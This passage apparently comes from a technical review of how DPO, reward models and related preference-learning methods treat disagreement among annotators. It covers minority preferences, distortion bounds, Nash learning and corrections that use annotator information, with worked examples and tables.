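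The prompts in the two halves were quite different, so a model could have used the prompt to predict which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers randomly picked half of the comparisons and had GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the original standard, its labels matched the human labels 63% of the time. The researchers then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

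| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
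| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks, although half of its labels came from a harmlessness standard that would almost always reject that answer. This fits the theory, in which a very helpful harmful answer wins often enough on helpfulness to offset its losses on harmlessness. But the two standards had equal weight, so the experiment shows an effect of pooling the labels, not a majority overriding a minority. It also tested only reward models, without training a chatbot on them or using DPO.

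The last four rows show the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the model gives each response a distribution of scores. In the mean-and-variance version, this is a normal distribution, and training maximises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}}\right)$$

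Here μ and $s$ are the means and standard deviations of the scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version divides the probability among ten fixed score levels. If the labels for a response conflict in a way that one score can't explain, the model can widen the distribution of that response's scores.

The mean-and-variance models worked well for detecting hidden context. The responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the models were trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% when they were trained only on harmlessness labels, but 53% when they were trained on both.

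Detection alone did not reduce the jailbreak rate. When the researchers ranked responses by their mean scores, the rate was higher than the standard model's. The rate fell when they instead ranked them by the 1% quantile, a score near the bottom of each response's distribution, which penalises answers that some labels strongly oppose.

This rule works for a minority that objects to a response, but not for one that needs it. Information on Pell Grants could have a low 1% quantile because most students would rather not see it, and the quantile ignores how much the information helps the others. The method also could not recover the ranking by average reward in the 90–10 example. With two responses, it can learn only from the 56% figure, and many different pairs of distributions fit that figure equally well.

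### How reward models and classifiers treat disputed labels

Real annotators often disagree, and usually not by mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets previously public only in aggregate. In 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about which response was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference. Some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

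The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs to find the causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one cause. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% of pairs, respectively. In MultiPref, 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request, and 16% involved safety. Most of this disagreement is about style, where deferring to the majority does little harm, but a substantial part is about other things.

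Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B. The models favoured one response about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. The idealised theory does not predict this. In the 90–10 example, the fitted gap is only 0.24, so the reward still reflects the close vote, and the dissent nearly disappears only when β is small. In the trained models, much of the information about dissent was already missing from the reward.

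Their alternative, like distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of rewards. It was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it can only learn from disagreements that remain in the data, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied hate speech labelling, where the stakes for minorities are clearer. In the HateXplain dataset, three annotators label each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 49% of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Annotators also marked the words behind their decision. On these hateful-or-offensive posts, 58% of the pairs of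 annotators who chose different labels had marked mostly the same words, which suggests that they disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech rather than misreading the post.

The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the proportion of annotators who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make predictions.

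| Result | Majority labels | Proportions | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Predictions on disputed posts that match a minority label | 29% | 31% | 31% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers side with the majority about 70% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 58% on the same posts if they measured accuracy against the majority label, as is usual. The 70% may include predictions that match no annotator. Some of the minority figure of 29% to 31% is probably error, because a classifier that had learned the majority labels perfectly would never match the minority.

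Keeping the minority's labels in the training data made the classifiers less confident but hardly changed how often they predicted those labels. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that preference training may have the same problem, but they did not test this.

### Minorities under DPO itself

Few experiments measure how people with minority views fare when developers train a model with DPO, and the available ones don't record how strongly the minority objects. The most direct evidence comes from *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which used survey questions on global issues and the shares of people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa who gave each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote responses expressing each view. In the preference pairs, each view was chosen in proportion to the share of people in that country who held it, and the rejected view was random.

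The researchers trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, first on examples of the responses and then with DPO on the pairs. They tracked the reward margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. During DPO, the margin rose for pairs in which the chosen view was the most common one, but it was negative and kept falling for pairs in which the chosen view was the least common. DPO also moved the models' answers away from the survey results. On the US questions, the distance between Pythia's distribution of answers and the survey's (zero if they match) rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

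When a model learns one ranking from people who disagree, somebody's chosen response has to rank below the one they rejected, so negative margins are not by themselves a malfunction. The drift away from the survey is more serious, but DPO's formula predicts it. If the rejected view is equally likely to be any of the others, the pairs follow a Bradley–Terry model in which each view's reward is the logarithm of its share. A model that starts with the correct shares then ends with probabilities proportional to the shares raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$.

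On one question, 56% of people thought the European Union was doing a "somewhat good job" on climate change and 8% thought it was doing a "very bad job". Even with β = 1, the formula raises the first view to 81% of the output and reduces the second to less than 2%. With β = 0.1, the first view accounts for more than 99.9%.

Yao and colleagues avoid this by training the model to pick each view as often as survey respondents chose it, then write a response that fits. Their method reduced the distance for Pythia on the US questions to 0.07. It requires data in which each response is labelled with the view it expresses, and it is designed to produce a representative mix of answers, whereas DPO is designed to produce more of the preferred ones.

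*MixDPO* (2026) reports the reward margins of a Llama model with about a billion parameters after DPO training on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of real annotators' preferences that record the annotators' education. On both datasets, education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have below-average margins. An overall average hides this because small groups contribute little to it. However, education is only a rough proxy for user type, and a lower margin could also mean that a group's preferences were weaker or less consistent.

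Some researchers regard minority labels as a problem to remove. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which applies DPO to image generators, found that performance fell as the proportion of "minority" labels rose. But the researchers created those labels by reversing randomly chosen ones, and they acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently. Random reversals are noise, so the result shows that noise harms training but gives no reason to discard the labels of people who consistently want something else.

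Better experiments would need data that identify annotators and include responses that matter to particular groups. *BA-DPO* (2026), which studies biases that most annotators share, had to add such biases artificially to one of its two datasets. The paper says that no known public preference dataset identifies annotators and also contains responses with markers of gender or race.

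## A middling response wins, and average satisfaction falls

DPO can also give the top rank to a response that hardly anyone strongly wants, because most users find it acceptable. Shirali and colleagues show this with three summaries of different lengths and three equally common user types. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones.

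| Reward | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but users choose it slightly more often than either of the others. Against the long summary, for instance,

$$P(\text{medium} \succ \text{long}) = \frac{\sigma(-3) + \sigma(1) + \sigma(1)}{3} \approx \frac{0.047 + 0.731 + 0.731}{3} \approx 0.503$$

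Between the long and medium summaries, type A's strong preference gives long a net lead of 0.91 of a vote. The mild preferences of types B and C together give medium a lead of 0.92, so medium narrowly wins. Medium beats short by the same margin, and users split evenly between short and long. If all three summaries are equally common in the data, the Borda scores are 0.502 for medium and 0.499 for each of the others, so DPO ranks medium first.

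### A narrow margin that careful labelling widens

A lead this small reaches twice its standard error only after about 100,000 comparisons between the medium summary and the others. The lead also depends on the exact rewards. If types A and B gave their favourites 4.3 instead of 4, the medium summary would come last.

The effect on the model is also small when β = 0.1. DPO fits a reward gap of only 0.013, which, with equal reference probabilities, raises the medium summary's share of the output from 33% to 36%. The best policy for average reward would reduce that share to 2%. Average reward falls from 1.22 under the reference policy to 1.21 under DPO, whereas the best policy would reach 1.33. With β = 0.01, however, DPO produces medium summaries 64% of the time and average reward falls to 1.12.

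No change in the sampling distribution can reverse the order, because the medium summary's win rate is 0.3 percentage points higher than its rivals' against every opponent. The margin is narrow only because users choose noisily. If everyone's choice precision λ doubled from 1 to 2, 59% of users would choose medium over long. If users always chose the summary they liked better, 67% would. Once λ exceeds about 1.1, the medium summary ranks first however strongly types A and B prefer their favourites.

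Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. There were three equally common types of user. One type wanted the response at the prompt's position, another wanted the response 10 places before it, and the third wanted the response 10 places after it. A response's reward fell with its distance from the one the user wanted. The policy with the highest average reward favoured the two outer positions, but the policy they trained with DPO favoured the middle one.

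### Whether the compromise is a good answer

A compromise winner can be defended as broadly acceptable. In the summary example, two of the three user types prefer medium to long, and two prefer medium to short. Medium would also win under a more egalitarian standard than average reward. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first response wins if responses are ranked by the product of utilities.

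Products and minimums depend on constants that can't be inferred from choices, so the labels alone can't support this argument. A related argument avoids the problem by comparing how much each type loses relative to its own favourite. With the medium summary, types A and B lose 3 units each. With the long summary, type B loses 4 units and type C loses 1. The largest loss is therefore smaller with the medium summary, and adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change any of these losses.

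However, the total loss is larger, 6 units instead of 5. Types A and B would also do better if the model tossed a coin between a short and a long summary. Their expected reward would rise from 1 to 2, while type C's would fall from 1 to 0. So if rewards measure how people value gambles, two thirds of users would prefer the coin toss to the compromise. Annotators can't express this preference by comparing one text with another.

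Halpern and colleagues also report the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. How much this matters depends on what happens to a user who gets a response they hate. A user who gets too short a summary can ask for a longer one, so there is little reason to give everyone a medium-length summary. The compromise is easier to defend when a bad response does harm that asking again can't undo.

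### Measuring the worst possible loss

In the summary example, the best response gives users 1.33 times the average reward of the one DPO ranks first. *Distortion of AI Alignment* examines how large this ratio can get. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the underlying measure, distortion, in 2006 to study voting rules that use only people's rankings.

Suppose each user gives every response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda(u(x) - u(y)))$. Everyone has the same choice precision λ. Write $U$ for average utility across users. A method's distortion is then

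$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{highest } U \text{ that any allowed policy achieves}}{U \text{ of the policy that the method produces}}$$

with unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half the average utility they could have had. The allowed policies are those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, or all policies if there is no limit.

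Without a limit, DPO puts all its probability on the Borda winner. The bounds depend on the factor

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

which is close to λ/2 when λ is large. No method can guarantee a distortion below $F$ if each user supplies only one comparison and there may be any number of responses. For the Borda count, the distortion is at most $F^2$, and the paper also proves a lower bound that approaches λ as λ grows.

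| λ | Chance that a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for every method | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

More reliable choices make the guarantees worse, because they reveal less about how strongly users feel.

### Why every method loses something

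The lower bound comes from a population in which every comparison splits 50–50. With λ = 5, suppose about 2.5% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the rest give the special response 0 and all the others 0.01. The minority chooses the special response over any other 99.3% of the time, and the majority chooses against it 51.2% of the time. These preferences cancel out when the minority's share is set at exactly the right level.

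The special response has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.53. But the labels would look the same whichever response was special, so a method can do no better than guess which one it is, and with a thousand responses it will almost always guess wrong.

The size of $F$ depends on the shape of the sigmoid. Near zero, the chance that a user picks a response changes by 25 percentage points per unit of $\lambda u$. For the minority, whose preference is 5 units, the average change is 9.9 points per unit. Mild preferences therefore count 2.53 times as much per unit as the strongest ones.

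If each user supplies several comparisons, a method could in principle find the special response from patterns within one person's answers. The bound still covers any method, such as the Borda count, that with $m$ responses gives a probability of at most $1/m$ to a response that loses to every other by majority.

The same fact about the sigmoid gives the upper bound for Borda. Let $\ell = (\sigma(\lambda) - \tfrac12)/\lambda$ be the sigmoid's average slope between 0 and λ, so that $F = \tfrac14/\ell$. For any two responses,

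$$\lambda\big(\ell\,U(x) - \tfrac14 U(y)\big) \;\le\; P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \lambda\big(\tfrac14 U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\big)$$

The Borda winner $\hat x$ has a score of at least one half, since the average score is one half. Averaging the right-hand inequality over its opponents shows that a randomly sampled response has an average utility $U(D)$ of at most $F\,U(\hat x)$. The winner also scores at least as high as the best response $x^*$, which gives

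$$F\,U(\hat x) + (F-1)\,U(D) \;\ge\; U(x^*)$$

Substituting the first result into the second gives $F^2\,U(\hat x) \ge U(x^*)$. The factor $F$ appears twice because Borda compares the winner with the best response only through how each fares against other responses.

### A limit on distance can make the loss exponential

Developers normally keep the new policy close to the reference policy. This sounds like protection against a bad ranking, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that it can make DPO's worst case exponentially large in λ. (Its analysis covers RLHF and DPO together, because both reach the same policy in this setting.)

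The construction uses three kinds of response. The version below has λ = 5, a minority of 3% and a majority of 97%.

| | Minority | Majority | Average utility | Wins against c | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.194 | 3.2% | almost ½ |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 3.6% | almost ½ |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.970 | – | almost 0 |

Suppose c makes up 99% of the sampled responses, with a and b at 0.5% each. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often users choose them over c. Most users prefer a to b, but they like c much better than either. They choose a over c 1.8% of the time and b over c 0.7% of the time, a difference of only about one percentage point. The minority chooses b over c 99.3% of the time and a over c half the time, which is enough to put b ahead. DPO therefore ranks c first, b second and a third, although users comparing a and b directly would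 choose a 71% of the time.

The error does harm only because the KL limit restricts the policy. DPO ranks c first, and c also has the highest average utility, but the reference policy almost never produces it. A KL limit of log 2 (about 0.69) lets the policy shift all its probability from a to b or from b to a, but doesn't let it make c common. DPO shifts the probability to b, which gives users an average utility of 0.03 when they could have had 0.194, about 6.5 times as much.

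As λ rises, the majority chooses a or b over c exponentially less often, so an exponentially smaller minority can put b ahead. In the paper's proof, the minority's share and b's average utility are both about $10/e^{\lambda}$, while a's average utility is about $1/\lambda$. With λ = 10, a's average utility is about 220 times b's, whereas without a limit the ratio can't exceed 25.

The example works only if almost all the responses annotators see are c, which the model almost never produces. With the numbers in the table, DPO needs a β of about 0.01 to make b 99 times as likely as a. At that β, c stays below 1% of the output only if its reference probability is less than $10^{-130}$. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how large DPO's distortion can be when developers sample the compared responses from the reference policy.

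### Uneven pairing removes the bound altogether

The results so far assume that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. If they instead choose which responses to pair, DPO's distortion has no upper limit for any fixed λ, even if the policy can move freely.

The proof builds a chain of responses for three equally common user types. Each new response gives zero to the type that liked the previous one best, and gives each of the other types slightly less than half of what that type lost. With λ = 5, the chain begins like this:

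| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average | Users who choose it over the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

At each step in the chain, two types gain a little and one loses a lot, so most choices favour the new response while the average falls. If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, DPO's rewards rise from each response to the next, and it ranks the fourth response first. It has almost no data comparing the fourth response with the first, though the first would win 56% of the time. As the chain gets longer, the average utility of its last response approaches zero, so the ratio grows without limit.

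Uneven pairing is also common outside model training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between pairs of models. *Distortion of AI Alignment* points out that its results apply there too, and that the leaderboard is designed to compare new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these figures describe populations and sampling schemes that the researchers designed to make a method fail, so they don't estimate how much real users lose. In the summary example, dividing the rewards by 4 puts them between 0 and 1, with λ = 4. The Borda bound is then 4.3, but the actual ratio is 1.33.

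The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every user got 4 extra units from any readable summary, their choices would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.07. Distortion is calculated using the least favourable zero point, and the most extreme constructions need responses whose average utility is close to zero. If every response gave every user at least half the maximum utility, no method could have a distortion above 2.

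Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting losses. A method with low distortion has a guarantee that holds whatever users want. For DPO with a limit on distance, the guarantee is very weak when λ is large.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each response a score. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the chance that a random user prefers its response. The goal is a policy that no rival beats on average. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and no limit on distance, this policy is a maximal lottery.

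With open-ended text, nobody can list all the responses and solve the game exactly. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers instead train a policy against opponents made from its earlier versions. Developers also usually subtract a KL penalty from each policy's payoff, and the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.

The distortion of Nash learning is exactly $F$, or 2.53 when λ = 5, which matches the lower bound for every method. The proof is short. Let $\pi_N$ be the policy that Nash learning produces and $\pi^*$ the allowed policy with the highest average utility. No allowed rival beats $\pi_N$, so its responses win at least half of their comparisons with those of $\pi^*$. Applying the right-hand inequality for win rates gives

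$$0 \;\le\; \tfrac14\,U(\pi_N) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)$$

and therefore $U(\pi^*) \le F\,U(\pi_N)$. Nash learning incurs the factor once because it compares its policy with the best one directly. The argument works for any limit on distance, since $\pi^*$ is always one of the permitted rivals. It also works however often developers sample each pair, as long as they compare every pair enough times to learn its win rate.

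*Distortion of AI Alignment* suggests that a plausible user might, 1% of the time, choose the worst response over the best. This implies a λ of about 4.6 and a worst-case ratio of about 2.34, which the paper describes as quite reasonable.

### What maximal lotteries do in the three worked cases

In each of the three worked examples, one response beats every other by majority, so a maximal lottery without a KL limit always picks that response.

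The lottery avoids the reversal in the example where adding $y_3$ changed the order of $y_1$ and $y_2$. Users choose $y_2$ over both of the others, so the lottery picks $y_2$ before and after the addition, as average reward does. But $y_2$ leads $y_1$ by only 50.2% to 49.8%. With fewer than about 200,000 comparisons of the two, sampling error could easily switch the lottery's entire output to $y_1$.

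The lottery doesn't help the strongly opposed minority. With only two responses, it picks the one that most labels favour, and 56% of labels favour the response that the minority finds offensive. It also always picks the medium summary, because 50.3% of users choose it over each of the others.

In the last two cases, Nash learning picks the same response as DPO with a very small β. This is consistent with its guarantee, which limits the loss without ensuring the highest average. A method that uses only pooled win rates can't distinguish the summary example from a population in which all users share the same slight preference for medium summaries, and for whom medium is the correct choice.

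### When queries take the place of voters

Similar losses can occur even if all users agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a model's queries as the voters. It assumes that a model learns a set of strategies for answering questions before preference training, and that preference training only changes which one it uses for each query. A query's vote is a ranking of the strategies by how well they answer it.

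In the paper's example, the model can't tell three queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The utilities below are one set that meets the paper's conditions.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $s_B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $s_C$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Strategy $s_C$ has the highest total but is never the best for any single query, so the Borda count selects $s_A$. Here the Borda count undervalues the compromise, whereas in the summary example it overvalued one. It can err in either direction because it doesn't account for how much better one option is than another. A maximal lottery also selects $s_A$, which beats each of the other strategies on two of the three queries.

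These labels are noiseless, so a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. If the labels followed a Bradley–Terry model with λ = 5, $s_C$ would win 56% of its comparisons with $s_A$ and 68% of those with $s_B$, and both methods would choose $s_C$. But noise does not always prevent the problem, since Zhao and colleagues report that their impossibility result still holds under a form of Bradley–Terry noise.

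That result covers any pretrained model and any method of training on noiseless preferences. For each combination, some set of utilities makes the trained model fall short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Unlimited comparisons don't help, even if the developers can choose them during training.

Zhao and colleagues think this helps explain why preference training has improved reasoning less than instruction-following or safety. A model that often rechecks its steps may give slightly worse answers to easy questions, because the checking is unnecessary and makes the text messier. On a hard question, checking may turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the model can't tell in advance which questions are hard, and most are easy, most comparisons will favour answers without checking, even if checking does more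 good than harm overall. Developers who already know that checking is valuable can tell annotators not to penalise it, but this doesn't help them discover useful strategies they haven't thought of.

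## Correcting DPO with information about who gave each label

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from pooled feedback. They then examine how much annotator information would be enough to improve on DPO. Annotator information is any record that links labels to the person or user type who gave them.

### Why anonymous labels are not enough

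Suppose everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ by 1 unit, so that 73% of labels favour $y_1$. If instead 90% of users are indifferent and the other 10% prefer $y_1$ by 10 units, the average gap is still $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, but only 55% of labels favour $y_1$. Concentrating the preference in even fewer users, with the average gap held at 1, brings that share closer to 50%.

| Users with a preference | Size of their gap | Average gap | Labels for $y_1$ if they prefer $y_1$ | Labels for $y_1$ if they prefer $y_2$ |
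|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 50.05% | 49.95% |

No method can guarantee finding the right order of two responses more than 50% of the time from a fixed number of labels, even if the average gap is always 1. Suppose a method could do so 60% of the time. Far enough down the table, the labels it uses are almost indistinguishable from coin flips. Given coin flips, the method would have to rank $y_1$ first about 60% of the time, because the users might prefer $y_1$, and $y_2$ first about 60% of the time, because they might prefer $y_2$. These add up to more than 100%, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other success rate above 50%. With $m$ responses, there are $m!$ possible rankings, and no method can guarantee doing better than picking one at random.

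By this argument, no fixed number of labels is enough. In any single row, a large enough sample would reveal the order (about 40,000 labels distinguish 50.5% from 50% at two standard errors). But even unlimited labels can't reveal it when two populations with opposite average rankings give identical labels. For instance, 56% of labels favour the response that a 10% minority finds offensive, but the same percentage would result if everybody preferred that response by 0.24.

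Earlier work proved versions of the impossibility for users who choose without noise and for users who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with rewards. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the more basic question of when pairwise data can identify what a disagreement means, without assuming user types or taking average reward as the target.

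### Two labels from the same person

The first repair by Shirali and colleagues accepts an approximate answer and needs very little annotator information. Write $\Delta_u$ for the gap between the rewards of $y_2$ and $y_1$ for user type $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap. A Taylor expansion of the sigmoid around $\bar\Delta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

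The term with the first derivative disappears because deviations from an average cancel. DPO in effect keeps only $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. The second derivative σ'' has the opposite sign to the average gap, so in this approximation disagreement moves the pooled percentage towards 50%, which DPO incorrectly treats as a weak preference.

The repair, first-order corrected DPO, puts the missing term back. Let $h$ be the implicit reward of $y_2$ minus that of $y_1$. The method replaces DPO's predicted probability $\sigma(h)$ with

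$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V(y_1,y_2)$$

and otherwise trains in the same way. $V$ is an estimate of the variance of users' gaps, and α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the expansion implies a value of 1.

Anonymous labels aren't enough to determine $V$. Shirali and colleagues prove this for all M-estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over individual data points and include most practical training methods. For example, if 69% of labels favour $y_2$, all users might mildly and equally prefer it, or half might clearly prefer it while the rest have no preference.

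Two labels from the same person can distinguish these cases. Suppose a random user could judge the same pair twice without remembering the first answer. Let $J_1$ be the chance that the user picks $y_2$ both times, and $J_2$ the chance that the user picks $y_2$ and then $y_1$. Their sum is the pooled preference for $y_2$. If all users were alike, $J_1$ would equal the square of that sum. Any excess is the variance, across users, in the probability of choosing $y_2$. Dividing by the squared slope of the sigmoid converts it into a variance of rewards:

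$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(h)^2}$$

People asked to judge the same comparison twice would remember their first answer, so developers instead collect two different comparisons from each person and train a second model to predict the chance that the person picks the second response in both. They then give this model the same comparison twice to obtain $J_1$, and once in each order to obtain $J_2$. The dataset has to show which two labels came from the same person, but it doesn't need names or user types. The method depends on the second model generalising from pairs of different comparisons to repeated ones.

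Suppose half the users prefer a fully explained answer by 2 units and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, and 69.0% of labels favour the explained answer, so DPO fits a gap of 0.80. $J_1$ is 51.3% and $J_2$ is 17.7%, which gives a variance of about 0.94 at the true average gap, compared with a true variance of 1. With α = 1, the corrected method fits a gap of 1.01.

The correction works less well when a small group has very strong preferences. In the example of the offensive response, the variance of users' gaps is 10.9, but the formula gives only about 0.6, because nearly unanimous choices do not show how strongly the minority feels. The correction also never changes a prediction of 50%, because σ'' is zero at $h = 0$. With only two responses, training that starts from the reference policy therefore moves towards the majority's choice, as DPO does. In the example, the fitted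 gap in favour of the offensive response would rise from 0.24 to 0.28. The variance measures how widely users' preferences are spread, but not whether a small group is far to one side. With more responses, the correction can change their order, because users disagree more about some comparisons than others.

### What unanimous labels reveal

The second repair is meant to give the exact answer and needs much more information about annotators. For every pair of responses, developers collect one label from each user type, and the types must be equally common. They then train the model only on pairs where all the labels agree.

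To see why this works, consider the chance that every type picks $y_2$, which is the product of the probabilities $\sigma(\Delta_u)$. The chance that every type picks $y_1$ is the product of $\sigma(-\Delta_u)$. For each type, the Bradley–Terry model gives $\sigma(\Delta_u)/\sigma(-\Delta_u) = e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying these ratios adds the exponents, so with $n$ types

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick } y_2)}{P(\text{all pick } y_1)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u} = e^{\,n\bar\Delta}$$

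and therefore

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma(n\bar\Delta)$$

The nonlinearity that separates average reward from pooled labels is gone. DPO averages the types' probabilities, whereas unanimity multiplies them, and multiplying odds is the same as adding rewards. The consensus loss for a unanimous pair is the DPO loss with $n$ times the implicit reward gap:

$$-\log \sigma(n\,h)$$

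Without the factor $n$, training would fit the sum of the types' gaps instead of their average. The responses would still be in the right order, but with ten types every gap would be ten times too large, which would have the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten.

In the example of the three summaries, type A prefers the long summary to the medium one by 3, while types B and C each prefer the medium one by 1. Pooled labels favour medium by 50.3% to 49.7%. If one user of each type labels the pair, all three pick long 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time, so 73% of the unanimous labels favour long. That share is σ(1), and the consensus loss fits a gap of one third, exactly the difference in average reward.

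A single reward function explains the unanimous labels perfectly, so the ranking no longer depends on which responses annotators compare. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, adding a third response or sampling one response more often would not change the order of the others. In the example where adding $y_3$ reversed the order of $y_1$ and $y_2$, 73% of the unanimous labels for the original pair favour $y_2$, with or without $y_3$.

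### Why the consensus loss can't use disagreements

Shirali and colleagues prove that disputed pairs can't affect the policy if the loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it always leads to the best policy for average reward. They assume that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give them. They also assume that there are more than three equally common types, that all of them follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that each type gives one label for every pair.

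The proof considers how the loss for a given pattern of votes changes with $h$. If the loss is consistent, these slopes must average to zero whenever $h$ equals the true average gap, whatever the types' choice probabilities are. One can therefore pick extreme probabilities. Let one type almost always choose $y_1$ and another almost always choose $y_2$, so that every realistic pattern of votes is a split. If only one further type is uncertain, the condition determines how the slope must change when that type switches its vote. If two types are uncertain, with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of choosing $y_2$, the same condition reduces to

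$$g \times (2p - 1)(2q - 1) = 0$$

where $g$ is the slope for one of the split patterns. This has to hold for all values of $p$ and $q$, so $g$ must be zero. The argument needs two nearly certain types and two uncertain ones, so the theorem starts at four types.

In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Shirali and colleagues describe the result as a fundamental tension between consistency and sample efficiency. Developers can avoid this tension by dropping one of the assumptions. The variance correction uses all the labels but gives only an approximate answer.

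### How rare unanimity is

If each type is evenly split over a pair, all $n$ types agree with probability $2 \times (1/2)^n$. Three types agree on 25% of pairs, and ten on about 0.2%. Each usable pair therefore takes an average of 12 labels with three types and 5,120 with ten.

Strong disagreement makes unanimity even rarer. In the example of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the two types agree about $y_1$ and $y_2$ in only 0.9% of comparisons. The consensus loss therefore has the least data on the pairs where averaging matters most.

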